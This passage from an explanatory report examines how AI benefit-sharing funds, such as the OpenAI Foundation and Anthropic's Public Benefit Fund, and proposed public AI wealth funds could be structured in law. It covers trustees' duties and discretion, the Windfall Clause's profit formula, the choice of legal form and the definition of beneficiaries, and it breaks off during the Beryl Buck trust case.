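# Governing funds that share the benefits of AI: trustees, their discretion and how such funds fail

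## What AI benefit-sharing funds are and which ones exist

An AI benefit-sharing fund holds money, shares or computing power derived from artificial intelligence and distributes the benefit to people outside the company that produced it. The fund may be a charity, a company, a trust or an arm of a government. It may pay cash to individuals, make grants to nonprofits, or give away compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that run AI systems. Two of the largest AI developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have each set one up. Politicians in the United States and Malaysia have suggested others.

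The designers of such a fund have to give a few people control of a very large sum that isn't theirs, and get them to use it well for many people who cannot watch them. Lawyers have worked on smaller versions of this problem for centuries, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### The people in a fund and what they owe

Suppose a grandmother leaves $60,000 to her neighbour Ruth, with a letter telling Ruth to spend it on the education of three grandchildren "as she thinks best". The grandmother is the founder (in trust law, the settlor), the person, company or state that creates the fund. Ruth is the trustee, who holds the money in her name but may not treat it as her own. The grandchildren are the beneficiaries, the people the money is meant to benefit. The letter is the charter, the document that binds the trustee.

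A large fund's charter may be a trust deed, a company's articles, an agreement among the owners of a limited liability company (LLC), or a statute. The people who do Ruth's job may be called directors, managers or commissioners. They are all trustees in the broad sense, because they have the legal power to decide what the fund does with its assets.

Ruth has two main duties, loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting for the grandchildren and not for herself, so she may not lend the money to her own shop, even at a fair rate of interest, unless the letter allows it. Care means doing the job as a sensible person would. She finds out what courses cost, keeps records, and doesn't leave the cash in a drawer for ten years or put it all into one company's shares on a tip. Care is about how she decides, so she doesn't breach it if a sound investment later falls in value.

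The words "as she thinks best" give Ruth discretion, which means she can choose who benefits, how much they receive, when and in what form. She may pay for the eldest's nursing course and spend nothing this year on the youngest, who is six. If the family complains, a court will normally ask whether Ruth acted honestly, thought about the decision and stayed within the terms of the letter, which allow school fees but not a wedding. It won't normally ask whether it would have made the same choice. The grandmother could instead have left Ruth no discretion by writing "$20,000 to each at eighteen". That would have stopped Ruth from dithering or playing favourites, but also from helping a grandchild who fell ill at sixteen. Much of the argument over AI funds is about how much of this discretion trustees should have.

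A fund for "humanity" differs in two ways from the money Ruth manages for three grandchildren. The grandchildren know about the money and can complain, whereas most of the fund's some eight billion beneficiaries will never hear of it, and there may be nobody with both the legal right and a reason to complain. Ruth also owes loyalty to the grandchildren, while the directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders. If a founder sets up its fund as a company that it owns, the managers may therefore owe their loyalty to the founder unless the charter says otherwise.

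### How the idea developed

Most later work builds on a proposal from Oxford, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). It suggested that AI firms bind themselves in advance to donate a large part of any profits so extreme that only economically transformative AI could produce them. The promised share would rise with the firm's profits as a portion of world output. A firm that sees only a small chance of earning such profits gives up little by signing early, and would presumably be far less willing to sign once they looked likely.

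The paper was brief on who would hand out the money. It listed four things for a distributor to balance (effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and the interests of the AI developers) and left the design to future research. The full report that followed, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), did "not offer a full blueprint for distribution" but listed options. To keep trustees accountable, a fund could require written reasons for key decisions, approval by at least two people, rewards for whistleblowers, outside review, and duties that a court can enforce. To make the fund legitimate to the public, the public could elect some trustees, international organisations could influence the spending, or individuals could gain the right to challenge it in court. Firms might keep some say over the money so that they would agree to sign. An appendix sketched three possible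 systems, one of which was already called the Windfall Trust.

The 2020 report acknowledged that these aims sometimes conflict but did not say how to resolve the conflict. For example, letting donor firms steer the spending makes them more likely to sign, but it also gives powerful actors more influence over the money, which accountability was partly meant to moderate.

Its predecessor also addressed the objection, still raised today, that governments could simply tax the profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall. They argued for the clause because it needed only the consent of individual firms, while tax reform needs a political majority, and because a private fund could send money across borders more easily than a national treasury can. The proposals of 2026 are still split between those that rely on a company's promise and those that rely on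 a levy.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, then began research on the missing distributor, a fund in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a planned roadmap covering legal structure, investment principles, payout formulas, governance and funding. Payments would start with the most economically vulnerable people and grow into an income floor for everyone. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. It acknowledged that nobody had attempted anything on this scale, and its plan depended on AI companies supplying the capital.

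O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues at Oxford defined a windfall as annual profits of about 1% of world output, and no company is near that. Money arrived sooner than they had expected, because the two company funds of 2025 and 2026 hold shares in the companies that founded them. The Oxford group had mentioned share-based funding as a variant, in which a firm creates stock for a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass a set level. If a fund depends on a profit threshold, its trustees may have nothing to decide for decades. If it holds shares, they can have a large sum to manage from the day it opens, and its value changes with the share price.

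### What exists in December 2026

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) benefits everyone. It lists life sciences and "AI resilience" (technical work on reducing AI's risks) among its first three programmes. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 American nonprofits that are to share $50 million in grants.

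The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is much newer. Anthropic announced it on October 18, 2026, as a wholly owned LLC. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", such as workers harmed by AI. The company put in 846.8 million shares, 5% of its stock, worth about $74 billion on November 23, according to calculations in Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) based on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic has given no timetable for payouts. The public does not yet know the rules for spending the fund's assets, though the company has promised more detail on governance in the coming months. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that the announcement was "more of an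 intention to do things in the future".

Two other Anthropic arrangements are easy to confuse with the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a benefit-sharing fund, despite its name. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its trustees can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, but the special shares that give them this power carry no economic rights, so the trust has no wealth from them to share. Separately, the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. No trustee holds that money for anyone, and no beneficiary could insist that the pledges be kept. The company's filing, as quoted by Canelakes, describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

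### What is only proposed

OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. Boston 25 News describes a fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay its returns directly to people, whether or not they own investments. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a more specific version, in which each leading AI company would give 5% of its equity to a US fund, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

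A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would put half the ownership of the largest American AI companies into a public fund under an independent commission. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the fund's estimated value at around $7 trillion and its first annual payment at about $1,000 a person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), citing the bill's text, reports that money could also go to housing and other public needs.

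On the right, Donald Trump has also shown interest. In June he promised a meeting with AI executives about "giving back something to the public", and in 2025 he had already ordered two departments to draft plans for a national wealth fund. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, is suspicious of this agreement between left, right and industry. He argues that a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and foreign competition. The worry has some force, because a government that pays its citizens out of AI shares has a reason to keep their price high. Zuckerman also reports a warning from economists on the left and right that, because the United States runs a deficit, any such fund would mean more borrowing. This objection is weaker if the companies hand over shares than if the government has to buy them.

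Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in late November that two ministries were studying an AI wealth fund and that he agreed in principle with Sanders's idea. *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (Lowyat.NET, 2026) notes that the government has not said who would finance the fund, who would qualify or when it might start. The Windfall Trust remains the most ambitious international design because it would cover every country.

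### How such funds fail, and where the evidence comes from

A fund can fail by not spending its money, even if nobody behaves badly. The trustees may wait for a better plan or a higher share price while the people the founder meant to help get older. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The same article cites Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, a small fraction of its holdings, but it acquired its present stake only in October of that year, and one set of accounts is weak evidence of a pattern.

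A fund can also lose its assets through bad investments or theft, and a public fund can lose them to a government that is short of cash. The most immediate danger for the company funds is that nearly everything they own is stock in a single firm. According to Canelakes, Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two sessions later. That drop, which was ordinary for a newly listed stock, reduced the value of the Public Benefit Fund's stake by about $8 billion on paper.

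Trustees may also deadlock or fall out with the founder, and members of the public may believe that the fund owes them something it has not paid. A vague charter makes such disputes more likely. When Boston 25 News ran its report in October, the AI companies had not settled how their schemes would work, how open they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries. A founder can easily launch a fund with such questions unanswered, but someone has to answer them later, when large sums are at stake.

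Guarding against one of these failures can cause another. Trustees who are required to spend quickly may have to sell shares in a slump. Rules that stop a finance minister from taking the capital can also keep it from people who need it. If every beneficiary can sue, trustees will find it harder to cheat, but they may also decide that doing nothing is safer.

The AI funds are too new to show which safeguards work. Anthropic's is weeks old, the OpenAI Foundation has held its present stake for little more than a year, and the public funds exist only on paper. It takes years to tell underspending from prudence, and a rule against political raids is tested only when a government wants the money. So most of the evidence has to come from older institutions. Texas set up a fund for its schools in the mid-nineteenth century from the sale of public land. Kuwait followed with oil money and Kiribati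 with phosphate money in the 1950s, and Norway set up a petroleum fund in 1990 that now holds well over $2 trillion, according to Zuckerman. There is also a long record from foundations set up by private founders, such as the industrialists Rockefeller and Carnegie.

That century of cases is probably a fair guide to how trustees behave when nobody is watching, or what politicians do with a large pot of money in a bad year, because the people involved have not changed much. It applies less closely to investment, because Norway spread income from one industry across thousands of companies around the world, while the two AI company funds have begun with almost all their wealth in the business that created them.

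## Choosing the legal form and fixing what the fund will receive

The grandmother who left money with Ruth needed only a letter, but a founder giving away billions of dollars in shares has to choose a legal form. That choice largely determines who controls the fund, what it may pay for, what it must publish and whether the founder can take the assets back. The main options are a trust, two kinds of American charity, a company that the founder owns, and a fund under its own statute. The founder also has to fix how much the fund will receive, because a loosely worded promise can leave more than a hundred billion dollars in doubt.

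### Trusts and charities

In a charitable trust, the founder hands assets to trustees, who must use them for purposes that the law regards as charitable, such as relieving poverty or advancing education and health. The deed doesn't have to name beneficiaries, which suits a gift to the public. Because there may be no named beneficiaries to complain, a public official, usually the attorney general in an American state, can take the trustees to court. The founder normally gives up the assets for good. If the purpose becomes impossible or pointless, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose.

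Some things an AI fund might do are not charitable in law. An equal payment to every adult, including the very rich, is probably one of them. A founder can instead try a non-charitable purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than named people. English and American courts traditionally struck down most of these trusts because nobody had the right to enforce them, but several jurisdictions now allow them by statute. The Cayman Islands requires its version to have an enforcer, a person outside the fund with power to hold the trustees to the charter. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a purpose trust. The form gives founders great freedom in drafting, but it also lets them pick the enforcer, and the public may never see the accounts.

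Public charities and private foundations are American tax categories. Most are nonprofit corporations with a board of directors, though a trust can qualify too. Both come under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which gives donors a deduction and in return requires the assets to stay in charitable use. If the organisation closes, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government. The founder can still sit on the board and choose the other directors, so these forms restrict the founder's use of the money more than the founder's influence. Both kinds file an annual return that anyone can read, and a private foundation has to list every grant. A private foundation usually has a single donor and faces stricter rules, including having to distribute about 5% of its assets a year.

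A 501(c)(3) charity can give people cash, but it can't easily pay people who are not in need. GiveDirectly, an American charity, sends cash to people in extreme poverty, and many foundations pay for scholarships. Mittendorf, the accounting professor, told the Associated Press that payouts to individuals would not be possible through a 501(c)(3), according to Boston 25 News, but that is too strong if taken literally. The limit still matters a good deal for AI funds. If AI puts a software engineer out of work and she owns her house and has two years' savings, a charity could help her retrain, but it would struggle to justify sending her a cheque.

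### A company that the founder owns

A limited liability company (LLC) avoids that difficulty because it is an ordinary company with a philanthropic aim. Its owner appoints the managers and can normally rewrite the agreement that governs them or close the company down. Boston 25 News reports that Michael Dell and Bill Gates put money from the personal computer boom into private foundations, while Mark Zuckerberg and other current technology leaders have preferred LLCs. An LLC has no minimum payout and has to disclose less than a private foundation. Its tax treatment is worse, because the owner gets no deduction until the shares reach a public charity.

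| Form | Who controls it | What it may pay for | What it must disclose | Can the founder undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust | Trustees, under the deed | Charitable purposes, including cash for people in need | Depends on the state or country | Normally no |
| Non-charitable purpose trust | Trustees, with an enforcer to check them | Almost any lawful aim in the deed | Often nothing to the public | Only if the deed reserves that power |
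| Public charity | A board of directors | Charitable purposes, including cash for people in need | A public annual return | No, though the founder may dominate the board |
| Private foundation | A board, often of the donor's choosing | The same, under tighter rules and with a minimum payout | A public annual return listing every grant | No, though the founder may dominate the board |
| Company-owned LLC | The company | Anything lawful that the company chooses | Little beyond the company's own filings | Yes, unless outsiders hold a veto |
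| Fund under a statute | Whoever the statute names | Whatever the statute allows, including equal payments to all | Whatever the statute requires | A later legislature can repeal it |

A founder can make an LLC much harder to undo by writing an agreement that requires independent managers to consent before anyone amends it, dissolves the company or moves its assets back to the parent. Banks that lend to a company set up to hold a single asset similarly require an independent director to agree before the company can file for bankruptcy. The founder could also publish the agreement and promise annual accounts. An LLC has none of these protections by default, so an outsider has to read its agreement to judge it, whereas charitable status guarantees a few things.

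### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic said in October that it chose an LLC for its Public Benefit Fund to move between different forms of giving. It keeps work that has both public and commercial value inside the company, such as safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, and the fund is for things that don't fit there. The company's main example is the labour market, where it has already committed $200 million to study and address the effects of AI but thinks "bolder approaches may be needed". The explanation is reasonable, because an LLC can pay workers who have lost their jobs whether or not they are poor, which a charity mostly can't do.

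The LLC form also suits a company whose founders keep control. American tax law generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock, apart from a small allowance for the foundation. Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so a private foundation with 5% of the company would probably have had to sell much of its stake within a few years. The LLC can keep every share, though doing so leaves the fund exposed to changes in the share price.

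Anthropic can move shares from the LLC to a charity whenever it likes, but it could never move them back. That is a good reason to start with an LLC if nobody yet knows what the fund should do. But the choice remains Anthropic's, and the public has to wait to find out what it decides.

Little has changed hands economically so far, because when a company issues shares to a wholly owned subsidiary, its stockholders still own, through the company, everything the subsidiary holds. The gift happens when the shares or the proceeds leave the LLC. If another firm bought Anthropic before then, it would also get the fund unless the terms prevented it.

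People outside the company also have little power over the managers. The managers answer to Anthropic, whose directors answer to its stockholders and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of them. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that in corporate law the rights to elect, remove and sue directors belong exclusively to the stockholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and in its registration statement it accepts a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people whom its conduct materially affects. But in Delaware, where the company is incorporated, only stockholders can sue over that balance, so a worker who felt that the fund had neglected her would have no claim.

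Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". He is right that the legal form leaves Anthropic in control, at least until the company publishes terms that bind it. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment in the same Boston 25 News report but found it "so abstract" that it was hard to discuss. He wanted the money to go to effective nonprofits that already exist, and warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who assumed their skills would carry over to philanthropy. Mittendorf saw a "gray area" when an LLC does something other than traditional charitable giving, because it is then less obvious how the public benefits.

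In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*, Bella DeVaan of the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies argues that without tax reform, nothing guarantees that even a public benefit corporation, such as the parent company, will act in the public interest.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. This would remove the managers' discretion and the founder's power to reverse its decision. How much each person received would depend on who counts as the public. The fund's $74 billion would come to a little over $200 for each American, or about $9 for each person on Earth. A direct gift would happen only once, so it could not help someone who loses her job to AI in 2030.

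Anthropic has said publicly that the LLC will use none of its Anthropic equity for lobbying or political giving. A charter would need more careful wording, because a ban on using "equity" doesn't clearly cover the cash a fund receives when it sells its shares.

It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the 5% contribution. In October the company made it subject to a stockholder vote, and the Associated Press reported on October 26 that the vote would come after the stock-market listing, according to Boston 25 News. Yet the company's filing shows 846.8 million shares as already contributed, according to Canelakes, which is hard to reconcile with a later vote. If a vote is still to come, the founders can probably settle it among themselves. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that four of the seven can decide any ordinary issue, and that each keeps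 a say until he or she has sold or given away 98% of the stock held at the listing.

### How large is 5% plus 2%?

In Anthropic's case, discretion begins with what the fund receives, although discussions of trustees' discretion usually concern what a fund pays out. Beyond the first 5%, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. Business Today pointed out that in October the company had not explained the baseline, how it would calculate the milestones or whether the stake had a ceiling. TechCrunch has since reported, according to Canelakes, that the baseline is the listing price of $83, which puts the first step at $124.50.

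The phrase "every 50% increase" has two natural readings. If the steps compound, each is 50% above the last, and they fall at $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. If each step is 50% of the baseline, or $41.50, they fall at $124.50, $166, $207.50 and $249. If the company triples in value, to $249 a share, it will have reached two steps on the compounding reading and four on the baseline reading, so the fund could hold 9% or 13%, respectively.

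| Value compared with baseline | Share price | Steps if they compound | Largest stake | Steps on the baseline | Largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $124.50 | 1 | 7% | 1 | 7% |
| 2 times | $166 | 1 | 7% | 2 | 9% |
| 3 times | $249 | 2 | 9% | 4 | 13% |
| 5 times | $415 | 3 | 11% | 8 | 21% |
| 10 times | $830 | 5 | 15% | 18 | 41% |

When the company triples in value, the two readings differ by four percentage points, worth about $169 billion if the number of shares stays roughly as it was in June. Both readings give the same first step, so a disagreement might not surface until the price had doubled. Mint describes the trigger as "each successive 50% rise in share price", which suggests compounding, though the filing may word it differently. The last row of the table is far-fetched, but it illustrates the reason for a ceiling. Without one, a board that read the rule generously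 could give two-fifths of a company to its own subsidiary.

Another gap is that Anthropic's announcement refers to the company's value, while Mint refers to the share price, and the two can diverge. A company that issues new shares to buy a rival becomes more valuable even if its share price doesn't change. Someone also has to decide whether one day above $124.50 is enough. Anthropic's stock swung by more than $30 a share in its first three sessions, so a brief rise could satisfy a rule based on a single closing price. An average over several months would be safer. The original 5% is a share of the company as it stood on June 30. According to Mint, the new shares sold in the listing have already taken it slightly below 5%, and it will keep shrinking as the company issues more unless Anthropic promises to top it up.

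Even a clear formula would leave the board free to add nothing. At $124.50 a share, the first 2% would be worth about $42 billion, and the other stockholders would bear the cost because each of their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. The board would therefore face each decision just when giving had become more expensive. Anthropic's programme for matching employees' donations instead follows a set ratio. Under plan documents that Canelakes cites, the company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that newer staff pledge. Anthropic could likewise commit to transferring shares to the fund on a fixed date after each milestone, without a new board decision.

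### The windfall function

The Oxford proposal of 2019 was meant to remove this discretion altogether. Its "windfall function" works like income tax, with rates that rise in bands based on a firm's annual profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. In O'Keefe and colleagues' version, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product. It owes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

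Their example is a firm that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they assume world output of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profits. Each rate applies only to the profits within its band, so the firm always keeps at least half of each additional dollar and never gains by earning less.

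For a firm with a 1% chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the expected cost at about $650 million in present value, not wildly above the $447 million that the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They thought such a low expected cost would make the promise lawful. American courts give directors wide latitude over donations and judge a decision by what was reasonable when the directors made it. They compare the clause to stock options, which cost a company little when it grants them and may later be worth billions. The argument weakens as the windfall gets closer, so a firm that waits until it is rich may find the same promise harder to defend to its shareholders.

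A profit threshold can delay payments for a long time. World output last year was $118 trillion, according to the World Bank figure in Mint, so today a firm would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $118 billion. Anthropic's total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. To owe $74 billion, the value of the shares in the Public Benefit Fund, a firm would need to make about $1.5 trillion in profit in a single year. It would owe a similar sum every year that profits stayed at that level, whereas the fund's shares are a single gift whose value may or may not grow.

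Profit is also easier to dispute than a number of shares. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that firms would escape their obligations through contractual loopholes or "strategic accounting practices", and thought that careful drafting could solve only part of the problem. Even honestly reported profit can mislead. Mint reports that Anthropic took a $94.3 billion charge in 2026, with no cash leaving the company, because certain notes that convert into its shares had risen sharply in value. A formula based on unadjusted profit would have counted this charge as a loss, even though it arose because investors valued Anthropic more highly.

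A founder could combine the two designs by giving the fund a fixed block of shares now, so it has something to spend, and adding a profit formula that no board can waive. The formula would need its own definition of profit and an outside accountant to apply it.

### Funds under a statute

Every form so far depends on a founder who wants to give, but a legislature can also take a share from unwilling companies. Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. If a company with 100 million shares paid by issuing new ones, it would give the fund another 100 million. The company would spend no cash and could go on building data centres, but each existing share would represent half as much of the company as before.

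Sanders wants the stock both for money, which would go first to direct payments and later to public services, and for control. With voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, the government could "block decisions that hurt our citizens". In an article he wrote before introducing the bill, Sanders gave this power to "the federal government", but the bill puts an independent commission in charge of the fund. The commission's ability to resist a president who wanted a company to drop a product or hire an ally would depend on who appoints its members and who can dismiss them.

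Owning half the stock would not automatically give the fund half the votes, either. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so a fund with half of the ordinary stock would have only about a quarter of the votes unless the law overrode that arrangement. This is presumably why a levy of this kind has to deal with board seats separately.

Sanders's case for public ownership is that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, code, art and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He compares this shared knowledge to oil, which Norway and Alaska treat as public wealth. The comparison gives the public a claim that doesn't depend on a company's generosity, and a reason to take payment in ownership rather than through an ordinary tax. It doesn't justify a 50% share, or paying only Americans from a fund built on the knowledge of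 all mankind. A more practical argument for public ownership is that voters can remove politicians who run a fund badly, but not the owner of an LLC.

One argument against state control is Zuckerman's worry that a government with a stake in AI companies will go easy on them. If the government also holds board seats, politicians could interfere in what the models may say or whom the companies may serve. Sanders himself concedes that a large public stake is "complicated" where AI is only part of a company's business. A half stake in Alphabet, for instance, includes half of its search engine and YouTube. A one-time tax also misses companies that become large later, unless the statute repeats the tax for them. A future Congress could abolish the fund or redirect its money.

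OpenAI's "Public Wealth Fund" would also be public, but its proposal is much vaguer about where the money comes from. In the passages that Futurism quotes, OpenAI suggests that policymakers and AI companies "work together to determine how to best seed the fund", which leaves the contribution to be negotiated with the companies that would make it. Altman later gave a figure of 5% of each leading company's equity, a tenth of what Sanders would take. The proposal also extends the fund's investments to the many firms that merely use AI.

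Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, when they need health care, food and housing that don't depend on the stock market. The concern about the technology industry applies more to Sanders's fund, which would begin with only AI companies, than to OpenAI's, which would spread its holdings across the economy. Dependence on the stock market is a fair reason not to use either fund to replace benefits that people rely on every month, but it is a less persuasive objection to a fund that adds to those benefits.

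Much of the dispute over state control is about votes, and a statute can separate voting rights from financial ones. Anthropic already has a class of non-voting stock, held mainly by business partners, that otherwise differs from ordinary shares only in its conversion terms, according to its registration statement. A public fund with similar stock would receive the same dividends as any other owner but have no say in running the company. That would address the fear of political interference in the boardroom, but the government would still have an interest in a high share price. Sanders would probably reject this arrangement because it gives up the public control that he lists first among the bill's benefits.

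## Defining who benefits and for what purposes

*Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) describes OpenAI's core mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Its $50 million in grants for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity fit that mission, but so would malaria nets for Malawi or a new telescope. Almost any payment trustees make benefits somebody, so a judge would struggle to find one that clearly fell outside such a mission, or a person whom the trustees had wronged by paying someone else.

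A purpose is easier to enforce if an outsider can check it against the accounts. For example, an auditor can test a requirement that at least half of each year's spending must reach people in extreme poverty. Anthropic has not yet published a requirement for its fund that can be tested this way.

### A class too large for a trust

English judges dealt with a smaller version of this problem in *R v District Auditor, ex parte West Yorkshire Metropolitan County Council* (1986). The council, which the government was about to abolish, tried to set up a trust for "any or all or some of the inhabitants" of the county. According to Brown and Pawlowski's *Re-thinking administrative unworkability in discretionary trusts*, the trustees were to promote the local economy, relieve unemployment and poverty, support groups working on youth and community problems, and publicise the consequences of abolishing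 the council.

That last aim was not charitable, and a charitable trust may have only charitable aims, so the trust failed as a charity. The court then considered whether it could be valid as a private trust, which requires a clear intention, definite property and identifiable beneficiaries. Lord Justice Lloyd was willing to assume that "inhabitants" was clear enough. He still held the trust invalid, because a trust with 2.5 million potential beneficiaries was "quite simply unworkable".

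The trustees of a private discretionary trust must pay out the money, and they must survey the range of possible recipients before they choose. If they fail to act, a court must be able to do the job for them. Neither trustees nor judges can sensibly compare 2.5 million people when they have so little guidance on whom to prefer. The problem would be worse for a trust for humanity. In an earlier case, another judge had said that a discretionary trust for everyone in the world outside an excluded group would be unworkable.

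Brown and Pawlowski find the rule too blunt, because the difficulty also depends on the size of the fund, the criteria in the deed and the trustees' resources, and because software can now find and pay large numbers of people cheaply. They would ask instead whether administration would use up a disproportionate part of the fund, and suggest half as the limit in most cases. That test would save a trust that pays everyone the same amount, but it would do less for one that leaves the choice to trustees, because being able to pay people cheaply doesn't help them decide whom to choose.

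A charitable trust avoids the problem because it serves a purpose, and its trustees don't have to survey everyone who might benefit. In *Re Harding*, a later case that Brown and Pawlowski cite, a trust for the black community of four London boroughs would have been void if it had not been charitable. But the founder has to give up every non-charitable aim, probably including equal payments to all, and the people who benefit usually cannot sue. For instance, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that former pupils of the Milton Hershey School could not challenge the school's decisions in court (*Alumni Denied Right to Challenge School*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2007).

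A non-charitable purpose trust also avoids the need for a manageable class of people, but the enforcer may be the only person able to complain. English law usually bans such trusts, so a founder there would have to rely on a disputed exception, which Morris examines in *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*.

The founder can also give trustees a mere power, meaning that they may pay members of a class but don't have to. Brown and Pawlowski note that the rule against unworkable classes doesn't apply to mere powers. This makes the trustees' job easier, but nobody can require them to pay anyone. Company-owned LLCs and funds set up under a statute don't depend on trust law, but without criteria their managers will find it just as hard to choose among eight billion people.

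### Choosing the recipients

An equal payment to everyone leaves trustees the least to decide. The charter has to define who qualifies (citizens or residents, adults or children, and on what date), name a reliable register, and provide for unclaimed money. With equal payments, officials cannot favour their friends, and each person can check what she is owed, as Alaskans can with their yearly dividend. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* goes further and argues for giving every citizen access to capital. A charter that did this would have to settle whether people could sell their shares, since many of the poorest would need to.

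Equal payments spread the money thinly. Anthropic's fund, for example, could give each person on Earth about $9. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. If only they shared the same money, each would receive about $106, and it would matter far more to them than to people who are better off. Charity law also favours this choice. The charter needs a poverty line and a way to estimate incomes in places where few people have payslips. Any method will miss some poor families and pay some that are not poor, so the charter should also specify which mistake trustees should try harder to avoid.

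Paying the poorest first may do nothing for the people whom AI harms. A translator in Madrid who loses most of her work is still much richer than a farmer in Malawi. A fund for displaced workers would compensate her, but someone would have to establish that AI caused her loss. The Straits Times cites research from the International Monetary Fund that AI will augment, downgrade or eliminate some 40% of jobs, a figure that includes workers who gain as well as those who lose. Employers who blame AI for layoffs may have made them for other reasons, and a graduate who never gets a first job has no layoff to offer as evidence.

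For decades, the US Department of Labor investigated whether groups of workers at a firm had lost their jobs to foreign trade, so that individuals did not each have to prove why they had been dismissed. An AI fund could take a similar approach with whole occupations. Its charter might require an outside body to list the occupations affected by AI each year, and the fund to pay anyone who loses a job in one of them. The fund would pay some people who would have lost their jobs even without AI, but that is probably better than investigating every claim individually.

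The charter must also settle whether foreigners qualify. One argument for including them is that the models contain shared knowledge. Another, according to *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), is that a leading AI firm may also depend on workers, users and natural resources in many countries, so the country that hosts or taxes it does not have the only legitimate claim to its profits. The practical case for a national fund is that a government already has registers and a tax system. A worldwide fund has to build or borrow both, and must also divide its money among countries.

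Trustees can pay for public goods instead of sending cash. Dennis and colleagues observe that cash is more flexible than a gift in kind, because people can spend it on whatever they need, including things unrelated to AI. But a household can't develop a malaria vaccine with a $9 payment. They also suggest a global fund for AI applications in development, modelled on Gavi, which subsidises vaccines for poorer countries. A charter that allows spending on public goods also has to specify who picks the projects, how they measure results and how to stop governments from cutting their own spending in response.

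### Purposes too narrow for the money

Some founders choose a precise purpose and then leave far more money than it needs. Beryl Buck of Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died in 1975 and left $7.6 million for the county's needy and for other nonprofit purposes "in that county", according to Augsburger, Chang and Meehan (1998), in *The San Francisco Foundation*. Most of the money was in shares of a small oil company. When Shell bought the company in 1979, the trust became worth more than $250 million.

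Marin was the nation's second-wealthiest county and had relatively few needy people. The trustee, the San Francisco Foundation, wanted to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. It argued that Buck would not have confined her gift to Marin if she had known how large it would be, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust*.

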